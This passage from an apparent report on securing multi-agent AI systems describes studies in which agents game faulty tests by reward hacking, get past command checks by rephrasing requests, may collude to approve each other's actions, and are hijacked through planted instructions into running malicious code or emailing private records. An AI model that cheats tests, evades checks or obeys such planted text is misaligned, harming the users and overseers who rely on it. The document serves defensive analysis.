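| OpenAI Agents, Qwen3 | 6% | 59% | 23% |

With GPT-4o, the planner stopped most of the harmful tasks in two of the three frameworks, but with Qwen3 the workers did much of the stopping. The reversal is clearest in OpenAI Agents, while LangGraph's planner still stopped slightly more runs than its workers did. A company that trusted a reliable planner and removed its worker agents' ability to refuse could therefore lose most of its protection by changing models.

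Neither planners nor executors did much to stop dangerous code. On the RedCode benchmark, no agent objected in about 80% of runs with GPT-4o in Magentic-One and LangGraph. With Qwen3, the figures were 99% in Magentic-One and 90% in LangGraph.

A refusal must also stop the action the orchestrator objects to. In OpenAI Agents, the planner warned about 44% of the attacks in ASB, but the run continued. The invoice company would need software that ends the run or withholds the payment when the orchestrator objects. As with the spending limit, the orchestrator would need only the power to refuse.

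Arora and colleagues argue that narrow instructions make workers less likely to refuse. Magentic-One's orchestrator tells its web browser agent to open a page or click a button, then decides on the next step. An agent that receives only "click the button" can't tell that the click will publish a defamatory post. In LangGraph, a worker may receive the whole job of publishing the post and carry out several steps by itself. On SafeArena, no agent objected in 66% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30% of LangGraph's.

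The explanation is plausible, but most of that gap came from the planners. LangGraph's planner stopped 52% of the tasks before any worker saw them, while Magentic-One's stopped 3%. Of the tasks that reached the workers, Magentic-One's workers stopped about 31% and LangGraph's about 34%. LangGraph's workers may have had a harder job, since its planner had already removed many of the obvious cases. Still, these figures alone don't show that narrow instructions hid much from the workers.

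### Narrow instructions and narrow tools

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of narrow instructions from that of narrow tools. The experiment kept the harmful tasks the same and changed how a team divided them. In one arrangement, a single executor performs one action at a time, returning control to the orchestrator after each. In others, the orchestrator works with specialists that each have only some of the tools, such as four browser specialists that separately open pages, click, scroll and fill in forms.

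The table gives GPT-4o's results on 100 harmful browser tasks and 160 harmful coding tasks. Each cell lists the share refused during planning, the share refused later and the share completed. In the remaining cases, the agents took some harmful action but didn't finish.

| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 75%, 1%, 10% | 84%, 3%, 9% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 94%, 0%, 5% | 53%, 12%, 14% |
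| One executor, one action at a time | 82%, 4%, 3% | 38%, 17%, 25% |
| Two specialists | 40%, 2%, 38% | 14%, 36%, 26% |
| Four specialists | 45%, 2%, 31% | 26%, 32%, 18% |

When instructions were given one action at a time, the browser team completed only 3% of the harmful tasks, the lowest share of any arrangement. Dividing the browser's tools among specialists raised the share to between 27% and 38%, compared with 10% for a single agent. The specialists almost never refused, as one would expect if they couldn't see the purpose of a click. But the orchestrator also refused much less often, even though it had read the whole request. The workers' lack of context can't explain that, so the orchestrator's own judgement seems to have changed when it had narrow workers to direct.

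In coding, by contrast, working one action at a time raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 9% to 25%, about as much as dividing the tools between two specialists did. The coding specialists refused about a third of all tasks, which made up for some of the orchestrator's failures. A request to write part of a harmful program probably reveals more about its purpose than a request to scroll down a page.

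On a third set of tasks, which involved operating a desktop computer, the teams completed between 2% and 9% of the harmful requests. These low rates are little evidence of safety, because the teams also completed at most 2% of the harmless tasks. Hagag and colleagues also tested five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, though not all on every kind of task. They found that the direction and size of the effects depended on the model as well as the task and the arrangement.

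In the browser experiment, the four specialists together completed three times as many harmful tasks as the single agent, even though each held fewer permissions. Least privilege did not make the team safe. The team could still do everything a browser can do, and the orchestrator could combine its abilities. Narrow permissions offer little protection against a user who gives orders to the whole team, though they would help against an attacker who controlled only one worker, since an agent that can only click can't fill in a payment form.

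One remedy would be to give workers more information. The company could send the payment agent the employee's original request along with the orchestrator's instruction. This would help the agent recognise a payment that makes no sense, and it would not expand the agent's authority.

### Central orchestrators compared with other designs

The SafeAgents tests give mixed results on whether removing the orchestrator, a potentially attractive target, makes a team safer. This table shows how often GPT-4o agents fully carried out the harmful task. In the decentralised teams, agents pass work to one another without an orchestrator.

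| Design | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, centralised | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, centralised | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |

Magentic-One did worse than a single agent on RedCode and ASB but better on SafeArena and AgentHarm. Arora and colleagues emphasise the worse results, and suggest that an orchestrator that fails to notice harm can carry out a harmful plan efficiently. The better results are equally part of the evidence, and the centralised LangGraph team did better than the single agent on all four benchmarks, so an orchestrator did not by itself make a system less safe.

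The two LangGraph teams are the closest comparison because they share a framework and a model. Removing the orchestrator cut the success rate on RedCode by more than half, and the agents refused about three times as often. The team without an orchestrator did more than 8 points worse on ASB and AgentHarm, and almost the same on SafeArena.

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison, testing ten models, from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 attacks in five fields such as law and finance. On their safety scale, where higher is better, Magentic-One averaged 32.1 out of 100. A swarm, in which agents choose who acts next, averaged 31.2, and a team that took turns in a fixed order averaged 26.6. In CrewAI, another framework, teams with an orchestrator averaged 37.1 and teams without one 36.0. These averages are close because of Llama 3.1 8B, which refused so much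 that its scores were far above the rest. With each of the other six models, the team with an orchestrator was safer, though sometimes by less than a point.

The orchestrator made the most difference when the attacker planted instructions in material the agents retrieved, as an attacker could do with a supplier's invoice. These attacks succeeded in 27.4% of cases against Magentic-One, 51.8% against the swarm and 56.4% against the team with a fixed order. Refusals don't explain the gap, because with GPT-4o the Magentic-One team refused in only 2% of cases, and in another 90% the attack failed without a refusal. The central plan may have kept the agents on their original task, but Kavathekar and colleagues also warn that an orchestrator is a single point of failure.

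None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the orchestrator's permissions. Yang and colleagues point out that changing the architecture can simultaneously alter who communicates with whom, what the agents remember and who has authority. They recommend changing one feature at a time where possible, and checking whether a failure persists when the agents no longer interact.

The first two rows of the table from Hagag and colleagues come closest to such a test. They compare a single agent that plans and holds every tool with an orchestrator that plans and leaves the actions to one executor. Separating the roles cut the number of harmful tasks completed from 10 to 5 out of 100 in the browser, but raised it from 15 to 23 out of 160 in coding. Differences that small could be due to chance. The test also covers only malicious users, who can ask for anything the whole team can do, whichever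 agent holds the tools.

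## Whether fewer permissions reduce what an orchestrator can cause

An orchestrator that can't send money can still tell a payment agent to send it. Supporters of broad permissions therefore argue that restricting the orchestrator achieves little, because the same payment is made after one extra message. Supporters of narrow permissions reply that the payment agent, or the software behind it, then has a chance to refuse.

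Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call it a confused-deputy failure when an agent gets around a missing permission by asking another agent or launching a new one. But an orchestrator's normal work also involves asking other agents and launching new ones, so a company can't simply forbid these actions. It has to check whether removing a permission from the orchestrator changes what the orchestrator and its workers can do together.

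### Measuring who can bring about an outcome

Chen and colleagues built AuthorityLens to measure this. They list the outcomes that matter, such as a payment reaching a client's account, and for each one they find the groups of people, agents or both that can bring it about. A group qualifies if the system's rules let its members produce the outcome without anyone else, and if it needs every member to do so. Agents come and go during a run, so a group counts if it works in any situation that the system's settings allow.

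The framework has three measures. Let *X* be the list of outcomes and *X*c the outcomes that at least one group can bring about. For an outcome *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the size of the smallest group that can bring it about, and let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest such group that includes participant *p*. If no group includes *p*, then *d*(*p*, *x*) is infinite and 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) is zero. The measures are:

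- System Authority = |*X*c| / |*X*|
- Authority Separation = the average of *m*(*x*) over *X*c
- Principal Authority of *p* = the average of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) over *X*

System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the whole system can achieve. Authority Separation is the average number of participants who have to act together. Principal Authority scores a participant 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, and 0 if no group needs that participant. These scores don't have to add up to 1. If a second agent becomes able to act alone, it also scores 1, and the first agent's score stays the same.

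The invoice company can apply the measures to a single outcome, the arrival of 9,400 euros in account X. In the table, O is the orchestrator, P is the payment agent and R is a reviewer whose approval the bank's payment service requires for every transfer.

| Design | Smallest sufficient groups | System Authority | Authority Separation | Score of O | Score of P | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
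| Broad | {O}, {P} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Narrow | {P} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Narrow, with a required reviewer | {P, R} | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Moving from the broad design to the narrow one doesn't change the first two measures, since the system can still make the payment and one participant can still make it alone. It reduces the number of agents that can send the money alone from two to one. Requiring a reviewer makes a bigger difference, because no single participant can then send it.

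The orchestrator's score of zero in the narrow design is misleading. Chen and colleagues treat creating an agent and giving it a task as preparation, and they count the parent as a participant only if the operation itself requires something more from it. But the orchestrator writes the payment agent's instructions, and the payment agent may follow them whatever they are. By Miller and Shapiro's definition, the orchestrator therefore has a great deal of authority over payments. If the payment service also required the orchestrator's signature on each transfer, the orchestrator's score would rise to 1/2, although it would gain only the power to block payments.

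AuthorityLens therefore measures what the rules let participants do, but not how easily one agent can persuade another, which a company also needs to know.

### What permission modes change in practice

Chen and colleagues applied the framework to three coding assistants: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They examined 13 configurations and 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials, deleting a file outside the project folder and deploying software. The table shows nine of the configurations.

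| Configuration | Outcomes possible, out of 599 | Possible for one participant alone | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, building | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, planning | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, most permissive | 552 | 545 | 1.01 |
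| Gemini, most permissive, with a model as reviewer | 552 | 11 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, planning | 76 | 69 | 1.09 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that were already possible. But it raises the share that Codex can achieve alone from 53% to 100%, because 279 outcomes no longer need anyone's approval.

The planning modes of OpenCode and Gemini have very different effects on what an agent can cause. OpenCode's planning agent can't use the ordinary tool for editing files, but it keeps a command line, which can also change files, and it can delegate to agents that have the editing tool. It can therefore achieve, on its own, the same 537 outcomes as the building agent. Gemini's planning mode removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

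Removing a tool takes away an ability only if the orchestrator has no other way to do the same thing. A command line is one item on a list of tools, but it gives access to files, databases, other programs and any online service the computer is already logged in to. If the invoice company removed the transfer tool from its orchestrator but left it a command line on a computer that stored the bank credential, the orchestrator could still send the money itself.

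Codex and OpenCode also inspect some commands before running them, but Chen and colleagues found that an agent could get past these checks by making the same request in a different form. The Codex agent could then delete files inside the project folder without review, though Codex's sandbox still blocked deletions outside the folder unless someone approved them. OpenCode had no sandbox, so its agent could delete files outside the folder without approval. The researchers reported the problem to both developers in September 2026. A payment system would have the same weakness if it relied on inspecting the payment agent's requests but left the agent with access to the bank credential.

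These results apply to particular versions of the three products and weight all 599 outcomes equally. Any route the researchers missed could only add possible outcomes or reduce the number of participants needed, so the real systems may be less restrictive than the table suggests. The framework also counts even a careless reviewer as a full participant, and Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission requests. Whether a second model is an independent reviewer is a separate question.

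### Workers that copy their parent's authority

Adding agents can spread authority in two ways. Chen and colleagues call it separation when a new agent's participation becomes necessary, as with the reviewer in the invoice example, and replication when the new agent becomes another that can act alone. They found a great deal of replication.

A Codex assistant passes its permissions and approval settings to the agents it creates. In the modes that require approval, the main assistant and each child score (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. In Full Access mode, they all score 1. OpenCode's Explore worker is meant for looking through code, but it can achieve all 537 outcomes alone, as can the main agent. Gemini's workers vary more. A general-purpose worker matches the main assistant whenever a command line is available, a read-only worker scores 0.115 without a model reviewer, and a help worker scores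 zero.

Even a reviewer can be a copy of this kind. The model that approves requests in Codex can run its own commands to inspect them, and can achieve 134 of the outcomes without the assistant.

Passing an orchestrator's permissions to its workers gives an attacker more targets. If the invoice company's orchestrator had payment permission and passed it to every worker, a planted instruction that took over the invoice reader would be as dangerous as one that took over the orchestrator. Removing the permission only from the orchestrator would not help if the workers kept it.

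The usual remedy is least privilege. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a worker that receives permission to read a document for analysis but not to write to the user's mailbox, so an attacker who takes over the worker can't write there. This limits the workers but not the orchestrator, which under strict attenuation must hold every permission it passes on.

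### Attacks that redirect the work

Dong and colleagues' attacks on a read-only planner suggest that an orchestrator without permissions can still cause harm when attackers mislead it. Several other experiments support this.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack called control-flow hijacking. The attacker plants a false status report in a web page or file. A worker agent reads the report and passes it to the orchestrator as its own. The orchestrator then gives the next step to an agent that can run code, and that agent runs the attacker's program. Each agent appears to be handling an ordinary problem reported by another agent.

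Triedman and colleagues tested five ways of coordinating agents in three software frameworks, using models from 2024. In the main test, a hijacking attack that began with a malicious web page had reported average success rates of 45% to 64%, although the rates listed for individual models average somewhat higher, from about 49% to 77%. Earlier kinds of planted instruction almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the harmful program when a user asked for it directly, but the hijacking attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of its runs.

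One of the five was Magentic-One, whose orchestrator can't run code. The attack still worked because the orchestrator could call on an agent that can. The experiment doesn't show whether an orchestrator with that permission would have done worse. Another of the five had its agents act in a fixed order, and attacks on it succeeded more than half the time. The attack therefore doesn't always depend on an orchestrator choosing which agent acts next, and the agents' trust in one another's reports may matter just as much. Mallick and colleagues' attacks on Magentic-One showed that newer models have not solved the problem.

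Some workers recognised the danger, but that did not always prevent it. In one run, a coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote it, adding a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In other runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models comply more readily with requests from another agent than from a person. They gave 18 models from 2024 and 2025 the same harmful command in three ways. Seventeen ran it when it came from a user, 15 when they read it in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Llama 4 refused the user's command and ignored the one in the document, but ran the agent's.

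The study counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the command even once in up to 18 trials, so these figures don't show how often a worker would obey. The study also gave the worker no job except carrying out the other agent's instructions. But a company might well set up its payment agent the same way, and then it could not rely on that agent to refuse.

### A leak despite access controls

An orchestrator can also combine two permissions that the designer deliberately gave to different workers. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a system in which one worker could query a staff database, another could send emails, and the orchestrator could do neither itself. The database worker could read the private table, which included social security numbers, only when the user was entitled to see it.

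These access controls prevented an unauthorised user from asking for the numbers directly. The attacker instead planted instructions in the public part of the database and waited for an authorised user to ask a harmless question, such as which department someone worked in. The database worker read the instructions and fetched the private numbers, which it was allowed to do for that user. The orchestrator acted on this worker's report and had the other worker email the numbers to the attacker, and no agent exceeded its permissions at any point in the attack.

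Naik and colleagues ran each model 3,000 times, using ten attacks, five harmless questions and three database sizes. The table gives the expected number of questions before one leak, as a range across the three databases.

| Model | Attacker knows how the database is organised | Attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
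| o4-mini | one leak in 1,500 runs | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks |

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record did not hold in a version without the email worker. There, the attacker's goal was to have the private numbers copied into the public table, and Claude did so about once in 78 to 500 questions, depending on the database. Naik and colleagues suggest that its training may have made it wary of suspicious emails in particular. They also warn against taking comfort from low rates, because at one leak in 500 questions, a company whose 100 employees each asked one question a day could expect a leak within five days.

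The choice of worker model mattered more than the choice of orchestrator model. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the workers, the attacker needed 6 to 16 questions. With the roles reversed, the attack often failed, and when it worked it needed at least 84 questions. As the worker, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instructions in its reports, which hid their purpose from Claude.

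Taking more permissions away from this orchestrator would have achieved nothing, because it had no permissions over the data or the email. A rule about the data, such as one that blocks emails containing private records from leaving the company, would have been more useful. Naik and colleagues recommend filtering every message between agents and alerting a person to anything suspicious.

### Misleading the orchestrator about its workers

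An orchestrator usually chooses workers by their names and descriptions, and an attacker can change both. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of labels that say which model a worker runs on in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. They ran a benchmark of 1,890 tasks on 16 systems. In each task, an orchestrator had four workers, one with a risky goal, such as following instructions in a poisoned file. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so every change went through a worker it had authorised.

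The labels strongly affected whom the orchestrator consulted. When the labels correctly showed which workers belonged to the orchestrator's own family of models, the orchestrator obtained the risky worker's answer in 25.9% of tasks. When the labels were reversed, it did so in 74.6%. The labels affected the resulting action much less, with the risky answer determining it in 18.1% of tasks under correct labels and 25.3% under reversed ones. In the paper's examples, the set of workers changed along with the labels, so the models behind the labels may account for some of the difference.

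Good advice often failed to change the orchestrator's decision. When another worker contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. The benchmark recorded only 760 such failures in 27,826 valid runs. Similarly, when all four workers had answered and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

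With the one orchestrator model tested, proving that the labels were genuine raised the score for harm at the end of the task in all three programs used to run the agents, though only slightly in one. Mao and colleagues think that proof of identity made the orchestrator trust the label more, even though the label had never shown whether the advice was sound. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements but lowered the final harm score in only one of the three programs.

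*Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* tested longer descriptions, which workers from outside suppliers often come with. The system had a planner and seven workers, and the attacker could change only the database worker's description. In the most damaging case, the new description led the planner to avoid the worker that browses the web. That worker's share of tasks fell from 60.38% to 3.77%, and the share of tasks the system completed fell from 84.31% to 37.25%. Judging by these percentages, the test probably had only about 50 tasks, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

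The database worker didn't have to do anything for the attack to succeed. The other workers faithfully carried out a bad plan. A sandbox or gateway would not have prevented this, because the attack affected the plan before any worker made a request, and every later request was permitted. Other altered descriptions made the planner split tasks into too many steps or demand needless checks, which more than doubled running time or token use.

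The remedy was to rewrite each description when the worker joined the system, keeping only what the worker does, what input it needs, what it returns and any limits on its use. This restored the completion rate in the worst case to 84.31%. The restriction would also affect many ordinary suppliers. In a sample of 32,000 descriptions from three public marketplaces, 23% to 36% of those from each marketplace contained something outside these four categories. The method also doesn't check whether a description is true.

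These attacks wasted effort and made tasks fail, but they weren't designed to make any worker exceed its permissions. At the invoice company, a false description might lead the orchestrator to stop using the ledger agent. If the payment service still compared each transfer with an open order, the company would pay some suppliers late but wouldn't send money to a thief.

### When removing permissions helps

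Whether removing the orchestrator's payment permission helps depends on what checks apply to the remaining routes. Suppose the company can install software that compares each of the payment agent's transfers with the ledger and rejects any that don't match an open order and the supplier's account on file. The table shows which agents could then make a correct payment and which could pay a thief. It assumes that the software works and nobody has tampered with the ledger.

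| Design | Who can make a correct payment | Who can pay a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Broad orchestrator, no check | Orchestrator or payment agent | Orchestrator or payment agent |
| Narrow orchestrator, no check | Payment agent | Payment agent |
| Broad orchestrator, check on the payment agent only | Orchestrator or payment agent | Orchestrator |
| Narrow orchestrator, check on the payment agent | Payment agent | Nobody |

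Removing the orchestrator's permission and adding the check together halve System Authority on this list of two outcomes, by eliminating the theft the company wants to prevent. Both changes are needed because another agent could still carry out the theft without the check, and the orchestrator could use its permission to bypass the check. If the bank's payment service applied the check to every transfer, however, the orchestrator could keep its permission and still be unable to pay a thief.

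Like OpenSSH's monitor, the check has to use information the orchestrator doesn't control, such as the order, the account on file or the finance employee's original request.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) proposes that such a check should test whether the person who started the chain of requests was entitled to bring about this particular result. A payment service may move money for a customer who has no direct access to the bank's systems, because the customer is entitled to have the payment made. Hardy's compiler fails the test because it overwrote the billing file for a user who had no right to change it. By this standard, the payment agent should check the finance employee's permissions rather than the orchestrator's.

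A worker's own judgement is weaker protection than a fixed rule, because an attacker can keep trying. If a payment agent refuses a share *r* of fraudulent requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − *r*ⁿ.

If attempts are independent, an agent that refuses 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of giving way at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model may refuse the same request every time, but an attacker can vary the wording. A rule that always rejects unknown accounts will still reject them on the tenth attempt.

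## Whether agents can check each other as two people do

A fixed rule can block a transfer to an unknown account, but it can't determine whether a supplier's request to change its bank details is genuine. The invoice company could require a second agent to approve such changes, as many organisations require a second person. Whether this would help depends on whether two language models can provide what makes the practice work among people.

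### Missile crews and bank clerks

The crews of American Minuteman nuclear missiles follow the two-person rule. When a launch order arrives, two officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. If the codes match, the officers insert their launch keys and turn them at the same time. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre must also verify the order and turn its keys before the missiles will launch.

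Banks use a similar rule called maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. One employee enters a transaction, and another has to confirm it before it goes through.

Both rules require separate keys, so that neither person's permission is enough alone. They also require separate judgement. The US Air Force expects each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, and a clerk who confirms whatever a colleague enters provides no protection. Finally, one person must not be able to fill both roles. This is why the missile's key slots are so far apart, and a bank has to prevent a clerk from logging in under two names for the same reason.

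Software can easily require two agents to approve an action. For example, a payment service can refuse any transfer that lacks two agents' signatures. It is harder to ensure that the signatures represent two separate judgements, or even two separate parties.

### How well people check each other

Much of the evidence about people comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses almost always did one. But the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

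The required checks made no clear difference to the number of errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 means no effect, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21. Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to (odds ratio 0.71), but that result is harder to interpret because the nurses chose which doses to check.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies were rated as good quality. One found a significant reduction in errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses double-checked as required.

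The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, disagreed with this conclusion. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* points out that all seven studies that tested the effect found fewer errors with a double check, although several were small or weak. It says that both of the good studies that measured errors favoured double checks, and notes that the nurses in them checked independently. The evidence is therefore better for independent checks than for the primed checks that nurses usually do. ISMP recommends a small number of independent checks for the most dangerous drugs, because staff who have to check everything run out of time to do it properly.

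Other research helps explain why checks lose their independence. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. A worker agent that treats the orchestrator as its manager could have a similar problem. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where the second signature had become a formality. One nurse there said of a repeated dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

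Extra protection can even backfire. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons:

- **Common-mode error:** one failure, such as a guard who secretly works for the attackers, defeats several protections at once.
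- **Social shirking:** each guard makes less effort because others are on duty.
- **Overcompensation:** people take bigger risks because they feel protected.

Ghaffarzadegan's own simulation supported two of the three.

How much these effects matter is uncertain. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) examined Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so that six guards are useless. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force becomes much more effective than it ever does in Sagan's version, and it never collapses. No public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth. Bunn also pointed out that a larger force has enough people to apply a two-person rule, which helps against a disloyal guard.

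### The effect of shared mistakes

Sagan's common-mode error is the main worry about two agents that run on the same model. Suppose each of two checkers misses a bad action with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *r*. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's result has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the covariance between them is *r* · *p*(1 − *p*). The probability that both miss is therefore

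*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

If the checkers are independent, *r* is 0 and only *p*² remains. If they always make the same mistakes, *r* is 1 and the formula reduces to *p*, so the second checker adds nothing.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides realistic values of *r*. It tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The table applies these values to checkers that each miss 10% of bad actions.

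| Correlation | Both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.16 (least similar pair) | 2.4% | 24% |
| 0.39 (average pair) | 4.5% | 45% |
| 0.60 (most similar pair) | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 (identical mistakes) | 10.0% | 100% |

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated voters are worth is

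*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With an average correlation of 0.39, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models could not raise that above about 2.6. The same calculation for people gave 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas Kohli calculated that independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8%).

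Choosing an orchestrator and a checker from different companies helps only somewhat. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Upgrading both the orchestrator and its checker could therefore reduce their mistakes while making the remaining ones more alike. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

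Neither study measured how often models miss fraudulent payments. The correlation could be lower if the checker has a different job from the orchestrator and sees different records, or higher if an attacker writes text that fools both.

### When one agent's example changes another's behaviour

The formula uses a fixed miss rate for each checker, but agents that see one another's work can influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems, each with a faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or stop and report the fault. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone.

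Vaid then put these agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheats showed the agents how to pass the test, but the label mattered too. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced this to 68%. Even before the record contained any submissions, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The agents apparently treated any cheat that passed the check as allowed, despite an explicit rule against cheating.

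This wasn't true of every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Another of the experiments is more encouraging for agents that check copies of themselves. A reviewer running on GPT-5.6 Luna approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though agents running on the same model often cheated when their job was to pass the tests. So two agents that share a model may not share every failure if they have different jobs. But this kind of cheating is probably easier to recognise than a plausible fake invoice.

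The reviewer didn't stop the cheating from spreading. Of the 172 workers that then saw the reviewed cheat, 59 cheated too, even though it was almost always labelled as rejected. The invoice company should therefore be careful about letting agents read one another's past requests, even the rejected ones. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

The timing of a warning also matters. When an honest agent warned its teammates about a cheat that had no label, 20% still cheated, compared with 82% when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. A worker's objection to a suspicious payment will probably have more effect before the approver signs than afterwards.

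### How agents can defeat the separation

A rule that no agent may approve its own request leaves a loophole. If the ledger agent and the payment agent can both make and approve requests, each could approve everything the other asks for. Every transaction would carry two signatures, but neither agent would have checked anything. The agents wouldn't need to plan this together. The same planted instruction might have reached both, or each might have seen the other's requests succeed and inferred that such requests were acceptable.

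Deliberate collusion could be hard to detect. Yang and colleagues describe two hijacked agents coordinating through messages that look normal to an observer, so their agreement provides no independent evidence.

An orchestrator that can create agents doesn't even need a partner. It can create an approver, tell it that the finance department has already confirmed the payment, and collect the second signature. Requiring more approvals won't solve this. If two of three approvers must agree and the orchestrator can create two of them, it controls the result. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that a guarantee that depends on the proportion of malicious agents means little if agents can create more agents.

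To close these loopholes, the company could have an administrator set the list of approvers and prevent agents from changing it. Approvers shouldn't be able to make requests, so that they can't trade approvals with each other. They also shouldn't be able to send money, since that would make them additional agents that could act alone, as Codex's reviewer can for some operations.

### A person as the second key

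A person seems the natural choice to hold the second key, because people don't share a model with the orchestrator, but it is hard to get them to pay attention. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accept 93% of these requests. By August, they were accepting 97%.

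A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared their answers with those of auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The totals that Anthropic published imply these results:

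| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

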